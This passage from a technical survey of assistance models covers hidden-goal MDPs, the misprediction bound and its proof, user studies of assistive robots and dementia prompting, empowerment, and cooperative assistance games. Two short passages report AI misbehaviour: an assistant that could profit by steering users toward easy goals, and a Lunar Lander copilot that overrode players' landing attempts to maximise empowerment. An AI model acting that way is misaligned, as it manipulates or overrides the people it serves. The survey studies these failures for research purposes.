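- The user always takes up help that matches an acceptable action.
- Unsuitable help costs nothing, and the user simply does something else that is acceptable.

The third condition excludes the earlier case in which the user had to spend a click closing an unwanted offer.

Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the world behaves randomly. But a simple rule now comes with a guarantee, which Fern and Tadepalli (2010) first published. Under this rule, the assistant never looks more than one step ahead. It keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done. At each step, it adds up, for every action, the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is acceptable. It then offers help with the action that has the largest total.

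An assistant that knew the goal would have its help accepted at every step. The regret of the simple rule is therefore the number of times the user turns its help down, which Fern and colleagues call mispredictions. The expected number of mispredictions per episode is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

H(I_G) = Σ_g I_G(g) log₂(1/I_G(g))

The proof uses the fact that each misprediction removes at least half of the probability still on the list. Suppose the goals on the list have total probability m. The assistant offers help with action a, which is acceptable for goals with total probability p, but the user does b instead. This eliminates every goal for which a was acceptable, since the user would have accepted the help, and every goal for which b is unacceptable. Let r be the total probability of the remaining goals.

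1. All the remaining goals accept b, and the assistant preferred a to b because a had at least as large a total. So r is at most p.
2. None of the remaining goals accepts a, so they do not overlap with the goals that make up p. Together the two groups have at most the whole probability, so r + p is at most m.
3. It follows that 2r ≤ r + p ≤ m, and r is at most half of m.

After n mispredictions, the goals on the list have a total prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so its prior probability I_G(g) is also at most 1/2ⁿ, and n cannot exceed log₂(1/I_G(g)). Averaging this limit over the goals, weighted by their prior probabilities, gives the entropy of I_G.

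For four folders with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the assistant can make at most 1, 2, 3 and 3 mispredictions respectively. The expected number is therefore at most

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75

The limit is the same for episodes of any length. If the user needs 20 steps to reach the goal, the assistant can expect the user to accept its help in at least 18.25 of them.

The actual number of mispredictions may be much lower than the bound. If the first folder branches off at the top of a tree, the second one level down, and the last two a level below that, the two directions at every branching are equally likely. Any assistant then guesses wrong half the time. A trip takes 1.75 clicks on average, so the expected number of mispredictions is 0.875, half the bound. Fern and colleagues use a similar tree with equally likely goals to show that no assistant can always do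 better than half the logarithm of the number of goals. In 2014 they described the gap between the two limits as an open problem.

If the designer has the wrong goal probabilities, the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For example, giving the four folders probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of the true ones raises the bound from 1.75 to 2.625. Treating all goals as equally likely would be safer, because it guarantees at most log₂ 4 = 2 mispredictions whatever the user wants. For the 226 folders, it guarantees at most seven.

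The guarantee holds only if the three conditions are met exactly. If the user once overlooks a useful shortcut, the assistant permanently rules out the true goal. For working systems, Fern and colleagues therefore use the full Bayesian belief, in which a slip lowers the probability of the true goal but does not eliminate it. This is more robust, but they have no comparable guarantee for it.

### Doors, dishes and folders

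Fern and colleagues tried variants of the averaging method in three settings. The first was the doorman game, in which users fetched wood, food or gold in a grid of 49 cells. Every cell had four doors, which closed again after one step. After each user action, the assistant could open one door, and it aimed to minimize the number of doors users had to open themselves. The second was a kitchen game with eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could open shelves, fetch, mix and heat, and could take several of these actions in a row, but only the user could pour. Twelve graduate students in computer science took part in each user study.

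In the doorman game, the assistant reduced user actions by 55 per cent when it used rollouts with its latest user model, and by 51 per cent when it kept the initial model. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent. Even an assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78 per cent, because users had to open the first door themselves. In the kitchen, the savings were 64 per cent with rollouts and 54 per cent without. Without rollouts, the assistant tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, as one would expect from the averaging method.

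No group of participants played without help, so the baseline in both games was the calculated number of actions a perfect user would need alone. This probably understates the benefit, because real users make mistakes. The kitchen figures are also biased towards overstating it, because they leave out the assistant's actions. Both games suit the model well because the experimenters assigned the goals, the lists of goals were short, and the best route was easy to find. Still, the doorman assistant saved about half of the actions even for users who took roundabout routes.

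More search helped only a little. With simulated users in the doorman game, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent, but the time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The search also had an unusual advantage, because it predicted the simulated users with the same model that generated them. In the kitchen, search made no significant difference.

The third setting was folder prediction, with 810 real requests to open or save a file. Fern and colleagues had the assistant revise FolderPredictor's suggestions after every click and consider all folders, instead of only those the user had visited and their parent folders.

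| Average clicks per request | One prediction | New predictions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The two changes together saved about 10 per cent of the clicks. Revising suggestions after every click, the part that needs a sequential model, saved only 0.03 clicks by itself and 0.08 when the assistant considered all folders. FolderPredictor had already cut the Windows average of 2.6 clicks nearly in half, so not much was left to gain.

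The experiment used real requests but a simulated user, who accepted every suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise took the best route. Because this user never overlooked a shortcut or opened a wrong folder, every click was reliable evidence of the user's goal. The experiment shows that the method works when its user model is right, but not how much of the saving would remain with real people.

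### A hidden trait instead of a hidden goal

The hidden variable can also be a characteristic of the user. COACH guides people with dementia through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracks their hands, and the system plays a spoken prompt when they seem stuck. The goal is always the same, and the hidden variable is how readily the person responds to prompts.

With a first version of the system, which used hand-written rules, ten people with dementia completed about 25 per cent more steps without a caregiver. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues replaced the rules with a POMDP. The system can give one of 18 prompts (six tasks at three levels of detail), wait, or call a caregiver. Finishing the task adds 300 points, each new step adds 3, and each prompt subtracts between 4 and 7, with detailed prompts subtracting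 the most. The user's hidden trait, responsiveness, is either low or high. The position of the hands is also uncertain, because the model assumes that the camera detects it correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

In this model, a person's failure to react to a prompt is evidence that they are unresponsive. Suppose that a responsive person reacts within two time steps with probability 0.8, and an unresponsive one with probability 0.3 (invented figures). If the system starts at even odds and the person does not react for two steps, the probability that they are responsive falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.35), or about 0.22. The computed policy uses this probability to time repeated prompts. Two steps after asking someone to dry their hands, the system repeats the prompt if the person is probably responsive, and otherwise gives them more time.

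The model has about 50 million states, and computing an approximate policy took 42.7 hours. In simulation, that policy earned 100.1 points per trial. A simpler MDP policy, which ignored responsiveness and acted on the most likely state, earned 95.6, a difference equivalent to about one prompt.

Boger and colleagues tested only the simpler policy with people. An experienced actor played the person with dementia, and a professional caregiver gave either her own prompts or those the policy chose. Thirty other caregivers rated six of the videos without knowing that a computer had chosen some of the prompts. They rated the human's choices higher on all five criteria, though none suspected that a computer was involved. The study supports the general approach to prompting, but it did not test whether estimating responsiveness helps.

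*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a later trial of a POMDP version with people with moderate to severe dementia in a Toronto care home. The system and a human caregiver helped in alternating two-week periods. Hoey and colleagues report that the system's estimates of the situation, including the users' mental states, agreed with those of independent human raters, which is evidence that a system can infer such traits from video. They published the effects on the users separately.

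### Helping before the goal is certain

An assistant that helps someone steer a robot arm with a joystick has to act many times a second, often long before it can tell what the person is reaching for. Many systems first predict the goal and help only when they are confident enough. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, instead model the problem as a hidden-goal MDP, so the arm can begin to help while several goals are still possible.

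Their user model has the same exponential form as that of Fern and colleagues. At each moment the user moves the joystick, the assistant updates its belief, and then it adds a movement of its own. It chooses that movement by averaging over goals. In this literature the method is called hindsight optimisation, but it is QMDP with costs in place of rewards:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Here x is the position of the arm, u the user's input, a the assistant's movement, b(g) the probability of goal g, and Q_g the expected cost of reaching g. If two cups stand close together at the far end of a table, moving forward reduces the expected cost for both, so the arm moves forward even if the belief is split evenly. Once the hand is directly between the cups, moving towards one takes it away from the other, so the assistance stops until the user's input makes one cup more likely.

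Javdani and colleagues consider it an advantage here that the method never seeks information. To find out more about the goal, the assistant would have to steer the arm to where users with different goals would push the joystick in different directions, which could mean working against the user. Because the user gives input continuously, the assistant learns about the goal without such manoeuvres.

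The assistant updates its belief about the user's goal from the joystick input alone, not from the path of the arm. Because it pushes the arm towards the most likely goal, using the path would mean counting its own pushing as evidence for that goal. The experts in the Lumière study made a similar mistake when they took users' responses to their advice as confirmation of their guesses.

In the first of three user studies by Javdani and colleagues, ten people with robotics experience used a joystick to make a robot pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joystick less with the averaging method than with a predict-first method. But they felt less in control, and one participant disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own". On average they leaned towards the predict-first method, though this preference was not statistically significant.

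The second study was about eating, an important and difficult task for users of assistive arms. The analysis covered 22 able-bodied people, who used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. With the predict-first method, the prediction was too uncertain for the assistant to help 69 per cent of the time, and help began after 29.4 seconds on average. With the averaging method, positioning the fork took only 18.5 seconds in total. The hardest part was turning the fork to point down. Every bite requires this, so an assistant can help without knowing which bite the user wants. Participants succeeded more often with the averaging method than with the predict-first method or no help. They clearly preferred it to the predict-first method, but did not rank it significantly higher than steering the arm themselves.

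This study also exposed a weakness in the list of goals. The camera sometimes gave a slightly wrong position for a bite of food, and when users tried to correct the fork, the assistant kept moving it back. The spot they were aiming for was not on the list, and joystick input cannot raise the probability of a goal that the model leaves out.

In the third study, people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the robot was meant to avoid the box the person was working on. The analysis covered 26 people. The averaging method avoided all collisions, while a predict-first robot spent 0.4 per cent of the time in collision. But the job took longer with the averaging method, at 65.9 seconds on average, compared with 60.6 for the predict-first robot and 58.6 for one that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. People spent significantly less time waiting with the averaging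 method than with the fixed-order robot, but the difference from the predict-first robot was not significant. Continual replanning slowed the robot's movements, so part of the extra time was due to the implementation rather than the model of the user.

Fern et al. and Javdani et al. both assume that users act as if the assistant were not there. But in the grasping study, some participants let the arm move mostly on its own and used the joystick only to correct its direction, while others resisted its movements.

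## What the single-agent model assumes about the user

Six assumptions about the user are common in single-agent models, including the assumption that users act as if the assistant were not there. Few models need all six, and which ones a model needs depends mostly on whether it contains a user model.

### Two models with one name

"Single-agent" covers two designs. In a user-as-noise model, the assistant learns from its records of situations, its own actions and what followed. The user is only one reason why the same action has different results. In a hidden-variable model, such as the hidden-goal MDP, the designer describes how the user acts given a goal, skill or habit that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant infers this variable from what the user does.

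Suppose half of all users accept a shortcut with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1 (these figures, like most of the click figures below, are invented). A user-as-noise assistant trained on all of them learns the average, 0.5. In the earlier example, an offer saved clicks if users accepted more than one in three, so this assistant offers shortcuts to everyone, even though reluctant users then need 3.7 clicks instead of 3. A hidden-variable assistant treats the user's type as unknown. After one refusal, it calculates a 0.9 probability that the user is reluctant. The next offer would then succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is below the one-in-three threshold, so the assistant stops offering.

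Gori and colleagues put both designs under one heading in a table that compares ways to model assistance. In their discussion, however, they describe the single-agent assistant as treating the user as noise and attribute the hidden variables to the two-agent view. They still expect an assistant designed from the two-agent view to solve a single-agent problem once it is running.

Single-agent models can also do most of what the two-agent view is credited with. Gori and colleagues list four things an assistant can do once it recognises the user as an agent: coordinate its actions with the user's, reason about what the user knows, sort users into types such as experts and novices, and infer their intent. Fern and colleagues inferred intent with a single-agent model, and COACH sorts users into types by estimating their responsiveness. What the user knows can be another hidden variable. A fixed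 user model is insufficient only when the assistant must coordinate with a user who is also adapting to it. The criticism that single-agent assistants treat people as noise therefore applies only to the first design, but neither design can represent strategic adaptation.

| Assumption | User as noise | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| The user's policy is stationary | Needed | Needed |
| It depends only on the present state | Needed | Needed |
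| The user is oblivious to the assistant | Not needed if reactions are fixed | Needed unless the user model includes reactions |
| Goals come from a known list and the assistant cannot change them | No list needed | Needed if the goal is hidden |
| Behaviour is near-rational for the goal | Not needed | Needed if the designer derives the user model from goals |
| Reward can be read from behaviour | Not needed if the designer supplies the reward | Needed if the goal or reward is hidden |

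### A fixed policy without memory

A user's policy is no longer stationary if they discover the search box and stop browsing through folders. Fern and colleagues' assistant updates its user model after every episode, so it can follow slow changes, but it never discards old observations. If a user moved up to Course on 160 of 200 visits and now does so on only one visit in five, the estimated probability of that move after 50 more visits is still (160 + 10)/250 = 0.68.

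Changing habits also make it hard to tell whether the assistant helps, which Gori and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. If the shortcuts are poor, the user may learn to ignore them and type folder names instead. The user then gets through the dialogs faster, but an assistant that treats the user as noise attributes the speedup to whatever shortcuts it was showing at the time. An assistant with an accurate user model could work out how fast the user would have been without help.

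In the hidden-goal MDP, the user's choice depends only on the current folder and the goal. If a person opens Presentations, fails to find the file and goes back up to Course, then under the model they are just as likely to open Presentations again as they were the first time. Fern and colleagues do not regard this restriction as essential. A stationary policy can depend on the past if the state includes that past, and in their kitchen game they put the history of actions into the state to preserve the order of steps in a recipe.

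State augmentation can repair both assumptions. The most direct form copies past situations into the state. If the user's next action depends on the last two situations, a state that contains both has the Markov property by construction. Gori and colleagues suggest deciding how far back to go with a statistical test of whether the situation k steps ago improves the prediction of the next one, given the present situation and action.

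The number of possible states grows quickly as the state includes more of the user's history. In the folder data, a state that holds only the current folder has 226 possible values. Adding the previous folder raises this to 51,076, and adding the one before that raises it to about 11.5 million. A record of which folders the user has already opened would have 2²²⁶ values, or roughly 10⁶⁸. An assistant that learns from experience also needs data for each combination, and the 810 requests in the folder study would leave most of the 51,076 pairs unobserved.

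Another form of augmentation keeps the state small by replacing the history with a few variables that summarise it. A program can learn these variables from data, or the designer can take them from a theory of cognition. Gori and colleagues say the second approach is more popular in human-computer interaction. One of their examples is an assistant by Nioche and colleagues that teaches foreign words. It uses a formula for forgetting to estimate the probability that the learner still remembers each word, and uses these estimates to plan the lessons up to the exam. But the assistant can't observe the learner's memory directly, so the MDP becomes a POMDP, which is harder to solve. The plan also depends on the formula being right for that learner.

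Augmenting the state also narrows the gap between the two designs. If the user-as-noise assistant adds the user's last response to its state, it will learn that offers succeed with probability 0.82 after an acceptance and 0.18 after a refusal. Once it has enough data to learn these probabilities, it behaves much like the hidden-variable assistant, even though it doesn't represent user types.

Augmentation cannot cover causes that nobody thought to include. For example, a user who changes jobs may suddenly start opening different folders, and the model could not have predicted this from past clicks.

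### A user who ignores the assistant

Fern and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. This assumption fails when a person notices that the assistant has guessed wrong and clicks more deliberately to correct it.

A single-agent model can, however, include a user who reacts to what the assistant does. In Fern and colleagues' own helper-action MDP, the state includes the help just offered and the user responds to it by a fixed rule, so the modeller can sum over the responses as before.

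De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, do the same for an assistant whose main job is to give advice. Their simulated user first picks an action and then decides whether to switch to the recommended one. If the user expects switching to raise the return by Δ, the probability of switching is

exp(βΔ) / (1 + exp(βΔ))

where β determines how reliably the user picks the better option. With β = 1, this user accepts advice that saves two clicks with probability 0.88, and advice that wastes one click with probability 0.27. The user is far from oblivious, but the assistant still has an ordinary single-agent problem.

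Problems arise when the user's rule for reacting to the assistant is unknown or depends on the assistant's own policy. An unknown rule is the milder problem, because the designer can add a hidden variable for the kind of reaction. The assistant could then learn, for example, whether a user lets the robot arm lead or resists it. This works if the true rule is among those the designer included.

The problem is worse when the user's response depends on the assistant's policy. Suppose the folder is again three clicks away, and a user accepts 90 per cent of shortcuts from an assistant that makes offers only when it is nearly certain, but 30 per cent from one that makes them at every opportunity. A cautious assistant measures the 90 per cent rate, calculates that more offers would save clicks, and starts making them all the time. Acceptance then drops to 30 per cent. An offer now leads to 3.1 clicks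 on average, against 3 with no offer, so the assistant stops making offers, and once the user trusts it again the cycle can repeat. The assistant cannot learn a single T, because T changes whenever its policy does.

If the user's trust comes from experience, the designer can again augment the state, this time with the recent record of good and bad offers, and the user's reaction to that record may follow a fixed rule. State augmentation does not help if the user reacts to the policy directly, perhaps after reading how the assistant works or by reasoning about what it will infer from a click. The user's behavior then depends on the assistant's whole policy, but the designer must specify an MDP's transition probabilities before computing that policy.

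An assistant that treats the user as noise does not need the user to be oblivious, because its data already include the user's reactions. But those are reactions to the policies it has tried so far, and the user may react differently to a new one.

### Known goals that stay put

A hidden-goal model needs a list of goals. Fern and colleagues leave open how an assistant could discover new ones, because goals, unlike states and actions, cannot be observed directly. They argue that a designer can often list enough goals in advance for the assistance to be useful.

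A user who wants to create a new folder has a goal that is not on the list. The assistant's probabilities for the listed goals must still sum to one, so as evidence comes in, some wrong folder gains probability. A partial repair is to add a goal called "something else", under which the user is equally likely to pick any available action. If there are three actions, this goal starts with probability 0.05, and the user makes two clicks that each have probability 0.02 under every listed goal, Bayes' rule raises its probability to 0.94. The assistant then has good reason not to intervene, but it still has no information about how to help.

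The model also assumes that the assistant cannot affect the user's goal, so the belief update ignores the assistant's actions. But a user who meant to save a file in Homework may see a shortcut to a shared folder and decide to save it there instead. A POMDP allows hidden variables to change, so the designer can easily add a probability P(g′ | g, a) that assistant action a changes goal g to g′. However, the reward depends on the goal, so an assistant that can change goals may score well by steering people towards ones that are easy to reach. Fern and colleagues considered it extremely important for practical systems to handle users who forget their goals or change their intentions, but left this to future work.

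### Reading wants from behaviour

Fern and colleagues assume near-rational behaviour only for their initial user model, the Boltzmann distribution, in which mistakes are random. People also make systematic mistakes, which repeat. De Peuter and Kaski give the example of anchoring, a reluctance to make large changes to a draft. Their anchored user, planning a day of sightseeing, will not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from the current route. An assistant that assumes near-rational behaviour will infer that this user has no interest in a museum across town.

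An assistant could try to infer the user's bias as well as their goal, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. Someone who refuses nine out of ten correct shortcuts may want to save clicks but irrationally distrust suggestions, or may enjoy finding the way unaided. Both explanations predict the same clicks, but opening the dialog directly in the right folder would help the distrustful user and make the independent one worse off.

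In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is a problem of principle. According to De Peuter and Kaski, they found that it is not always possible to identify both biases and rewards from observed behaviour. Their paper's title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, rules out choosing between the explanations by preferring the simplest.

The Boltzmann formula gives a small illustration. For a single choice between actions with values Q,

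exp(K · Q) = exp((−K) · (−Q))

so a user who mostly picks the best action has exactly the same choice probabilities as a user with opposite values who mostly picks the worst. No number of clicks will separate them. A richer state does not help either, because a hidden bias is one more unknown for the same clicks to determine. The assistant needs an assumption from outside the data, for instance that people rarely prefer what they keep avoiding. Gori and colleagues make a related point about rationality. Since some reward function makes any given behaviour optimal, calling users rational is unfalsifiable, and the difficulty lies in choosing among the reward functions that fit.

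An assistant that treats the user as noise does not have to infer what the user wants if the designer supplies the reward, such as a penalty for each click. The designer then has to be right about what the user wants.

### Inferring biases along with goals

De Peuter and Kaski make joint inference workable by restricting the possible biases to a family with a few parameters. Their assistant keeps a belief over the reward parameters ω and the bias parameters θ, and updates it after each response to advice. It plans with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulated run draws one pair (θ, ω) from the belief and plays out what such a user would do, so the search also accounts for what the assistant would learn from a piece of advice. In the sightseeing case, a suggestion close to the current route is informative because a person who dislikes museums will probably refuse even a nearby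 one, while an anchored museum-lover will probably accept.

The first test was a trip-planning problem with 100 sights and a 12-hour limit. There were 75 runs, and about half of the simulated users were anchored. From 18 interactions onward, users who received advice had better trips than under any baseline. The baselines included unassisted users and systems that first learned the reward and then took over. Versions of the assistant that assumed all users were anchored, or that none were, did significantly worse after 11 interactions.

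In the second test, the task was to manage a stock of three products, and users were biased towards optimism or pessimism about demand. Over 20 runs, advised users earned an average reward of 185.5, compared with 123.7 for unassisted users and 165.6 for the best system that learned the reward and then automated the task. A system that knew the true reward and automated everything earned 187.6.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the lead over automation to the user's freedom to reject bad advice. They consider the differences in how accurately the methods learned the reward too small to explain it. The comparison with fixed assumptions about bias is better evidence that inferring the bias matters.

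De Peuter and Kaski simulated all their users with the same form of user model that the assistant used to interpret them. They did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of people. Their users also respond to advice by a rule that stays fixed for the whole episode, so receiving useless suggestions does not make them less receptive to later ones.

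### Helping without inferring a goal

Another approach is to stop asking what the user wants and to increase what the user can do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, build an assistant around empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. For a sequence A of user actions and the state S_T in which the user ends up T steps later, the empowerment of state s is

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s)

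where p(A) is a probability distribution over action sequences and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S_T. If actions have predictable effects, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the user can reach. A user with four folders one click away has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Shortcuts to three more folders raise this to log₂ 7, about 2.8 bits, and a shortcut to a folder that is already one click away adds nothing.

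Du and colleagues add a weighted version of this quantity to the assistant's ordinary reward. Their model is an MDP in which the user's unknown policy is part of the transition function, so it follows the user-as-noise design. The model does not use a list of goals or assume the user is rational, but the assistant must know what the user's actions can achieve.

They compared it with goal inference in a grid where the assistant could move heavy blocks surrounding a simulated person. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

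| Method | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, every space a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two goals, true one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the situation never changed. An empowerment assistant would move the block because the block restricts the person's movements.

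Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot could override the controls but could not see the site. Because exact empowerment takes too long to compute, they estimated it from the spread of the lander's final positions in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of games when the copilot's reward included this estimate and in 17 per cent when it did not. The copilot had learned to steady the craft, but when the weight on empowerment was too high, it kept the lander hovering and overrode attempts to land, because a craft in mid-air can reach more positions.

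Counting every reachable state gives weight to many states that users don't care about. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead proposes effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the user's actions under the policies that the user and assistant actually follow. Shortcuts to folders that the user never opens would add little to this measure. The method doesn't need a model of the user's reward, but its formal guarantee is a lower bound on reward averaged over many possible reward functions. An assistant could meet that bound and still do badly for a user who only ever wants three folders. The proof also assumes that the user is Boltzmann-rational, that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that the user can eventually reach every state.

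## Models with two decision-makers, and their reduction to one

A single-agent model can describe a user who reacts to what is on the screen, but not one who settles on a way of working because of the assistant's policy. To describe the second kind of user, the modeller has to avoid fixing the user's policy in advance and give the user their own observations and rewards.

### Stochastic games

The partially observable stochastic game, or POSG, extends the POMDP to several agents. Gori and colleagues define it by these parts:

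- I, the set of agents, here the user and the assistant.
- S, the set of states of the world.
- A_i, the actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action a.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a moves the world from s to s′.
- R_i(s, a, s′), the reward that agent i receives for this move.
- Ω_i and O_i, the observations that agent i may receive and their probabilities.

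In every round, each agent receives an observation and uses its own policy to choose an action. The joint action moves the world to a new state, and each agent gets its own reward. If the set of agents I contains only one agent, the POSG is a POMDP.

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a POSG in which all agents share one reward. Each agent may see only part of the situation and has to act on what it sees.

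An assistance game is a special case of a Dec-POMDP. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a user and an assistant who both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Both receive the reward R(s, a_U, a_A; θ), where θ stands for what the user wants, such as a particular folder. θ is drawn at the start from a distribution that both know, but only the user sees its value. The assistant always aims to maximise the user's reward, and learns what that reward is during the game. This differs from copying the user's wants. A robot that has learned that its owner wants coffee in the morning should bring the owner coffee, not want coffee itself.

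Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues as a special case of their own model in which θ is the goal, although the user in Fern's model has no decisions to make.

### The turn-by-turn model

Agents in a POSG act simultaneously, whereas a user and an interface usually take turns. Gori and colleagues therefore propose a version with alternating moves. They split the state into a task state s_T, a user state s_U and an assistant state s_A, and each round has four turns:

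1. The user observes part of the joint state and updates s_U. In the folder dialog, the user reads the three icons, and their trust in shortcuts falls if none of them fits.
2. The user acts, for instance by opening a subfolder, and the task state changes.
3. The assistant observes the result and updates s_A, which may hold its belief about the user's goal.
4. The assistant acts, for instance by choosing new icons, and the task state changes again.

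Four kinds of function describe all this. For agent i, they are

- the observation function P_i(o_i | s_T, s_U, s_A)
- the internal transition P_i(s_i′ | o_i, s_i)
- the policy π_i(a_i | s_i′, o_i)
- the external transition P(s_T′ | s_T, a_i), which gives the effect of the action on the task.

The model is equivalent to a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). To convert it, the modeller adds the turn number to the state and limits each agent to one action, "do nothing", when it isn't that agent's turn.

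The single-agent transition function multiplied these pieces together and summed over them. Here they stay separate, so a designer can change one and work out the effect. Each function can also return a reward, so the model can assign separate penalties for the user's effort in reading a suggestion and in clicking it.

Gori and colleagues illustrate the model with BIGPoint, a technique that helps people move a cursor along a line to a target. The user's state is the target they want, and the assistant's state is a belief over the targets. The user presses left or right (a_U = −1 or 1), with probability ε of pressing the wrong way. The assistant chooses the gain a_A, which sets how far the cursor jumps, so a cursor at P moves to P + a_U × a_A. If ε is 0.1 and two equally likely targets lie on opposite sides of the cursor, a press to the right raises the probability of the right-hand target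 to 0.9. BIGPoint then chooses the cursor's next position to reduce its remaining uncertainty about the target as much as it can. Other pointing techniques fit the same model with a different assistant policy. The simplest mouse setting, for example, is a policy that always picks the same gain.

CoopIHC, a software library by the same group, has a separate object for each function in the model. A bundle object joins a user, an assistant and a task, and runs the turns in order. A policy object can contain a simple rule, a neural network or a language model. Researchers can therefore try several assistant policies on the same simulated user, or one policy on several users, without rewriting the rest. The library only specifies the interaction, so researchers need other software to find a good policy.

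### Why the best assistant depends on the user's response

The user's expected reward J_U(π_U, π_A) depends on both policies, so the earlier definition of the best assistance identifies an assistant only once we specify how the user will behave.

Suppose that a user can find files by browsing through folders (habit A) or by typing part of a name into a search box (habit B). The assistant has one panel and can fill it with folder shortcuts, which help with habit A, or with search completions, which help with habit B. The table shows invented figures for the number of clicks saved per dialog.

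| | Assistant prepares for A | Assistant prepares for B |
|---|---|---|
| User has habit A | 2 | 0 |
| User has habit B | 0 | 3 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other agent. If the user has habit A, the assistant's best response is to prepare for A, and if the assistant prepares for A, the user's best response is to keep habit A. A pair of policies that are best responses to each other is an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing alone. Both agents choosing A is an equilibrium that saves 2 clicks. Both choosing B is another, and saves 3. The second pair is also the joint optimum, the pair with the highest reward of all. (There is a third equilibrium in which each agent independently picks A with probability 0.6 at random. It saves only 1.2 clicks on average.)

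An assistant that takes habit A as fixed stays at a payoff of 2. More data will not help, because a user given folder shortcuts has good reason to keep browsing. Even if the user sometimes searches, the assistant will not switch until the share p of dialogs in which it sees habit B exceeds 40 per cent, when 3p is greater than 2(1 − p).

Whether the assistant should prepare for B depends on what the user would do next:

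- If the user will never change, preparing for B saves nothing and the assistant should stay with A.
- If the user immediately adopts whichever habit works best, the assistant should prepare for B.
- If the user needs five dialogs to change, preparing for B saves nothing in those five and 3 clicks in each one after that. It overtakes the steady 2 clicks only after 15 dialogs.

The definition is harder to complete when the two agents have different rewards, because they lack the common standard that a shared reward provides, the joint optimum. Gori and colleagues ask whether a solution should then maximise the average reward, keep the rewards roughly equal, or be an equilibrium. In the example, requiring an equilibrium does not single out one solution, since A and B are both equilibria.

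### Known and unknown policies

A modeller rarely has to find both policies at once. Gori and colleagues sort the uses of a POSG by which policies the modeller already knows.

| User's policy | Assistant's policy | Problem that remains | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | None | Simulating and evaluating a design |
| Unknown | Known | The user's MDP or POMDP | Predicting user behaviour, such as typing with autocorrect |
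| Known | Unknown | The assistant's MDP or POMDP | Designing an assistant, such as the teacher of foreign words |
| Unknown | Unknown | A Dec-POMDP or POSG | Designing for users who learn at the same time |

In the habit example, knowing both policies identifies one cell of the table. Knowing only one leaves a row or column from which to choose the better cell, and knowing neither requires searching the whole table.

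Iterated best response avoids the last case by alternating between the two before it. It finds the best assistant for the present user, then the best user policy for that assistant, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention it as a possible approximation. In the habit example, it never leaves habit A if it starts there, since each agent's best response to A is A.

### The cost of the full game

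Gori and colleagues cite a proof that Dec-POMDPs with a finite horizon are NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. The same is widely believed, but unproven, for the PSPACE-complete problems that arise with a single assistant. A POSG with arbitrary rewards is at least as hard as a Dec-POMDP.

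Part of the difficulty is the number of possible policies. Suppose each agent has two actions and makes one of two observations between actions. An agent that acts three times can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations and must choose an action for each, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Two such agents have 128² = 16,384 possible pairs of policies. If each agent acts five times, it can face 31 situations and has about 2.1 billion policies, which gives about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. The number of situations grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations.

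Gori and colleagues suggest comparing design problems by these complexity classes. If adaptive menus reduce to a POMDP, while writing a text with a proactive assistant requires a Dec-POMDP, the writing problem is computationally harder. However, the classes describe worst cases, so a small writing task may still be easier to solve than a menu with billions of possible rearrangements.

In practice, researchers use approximate methods, a common one being centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a single program receives both agents' observations and chooses both agents' actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. For an assistive interface, the user has to be simulated during training.

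### Fixing the user's policy

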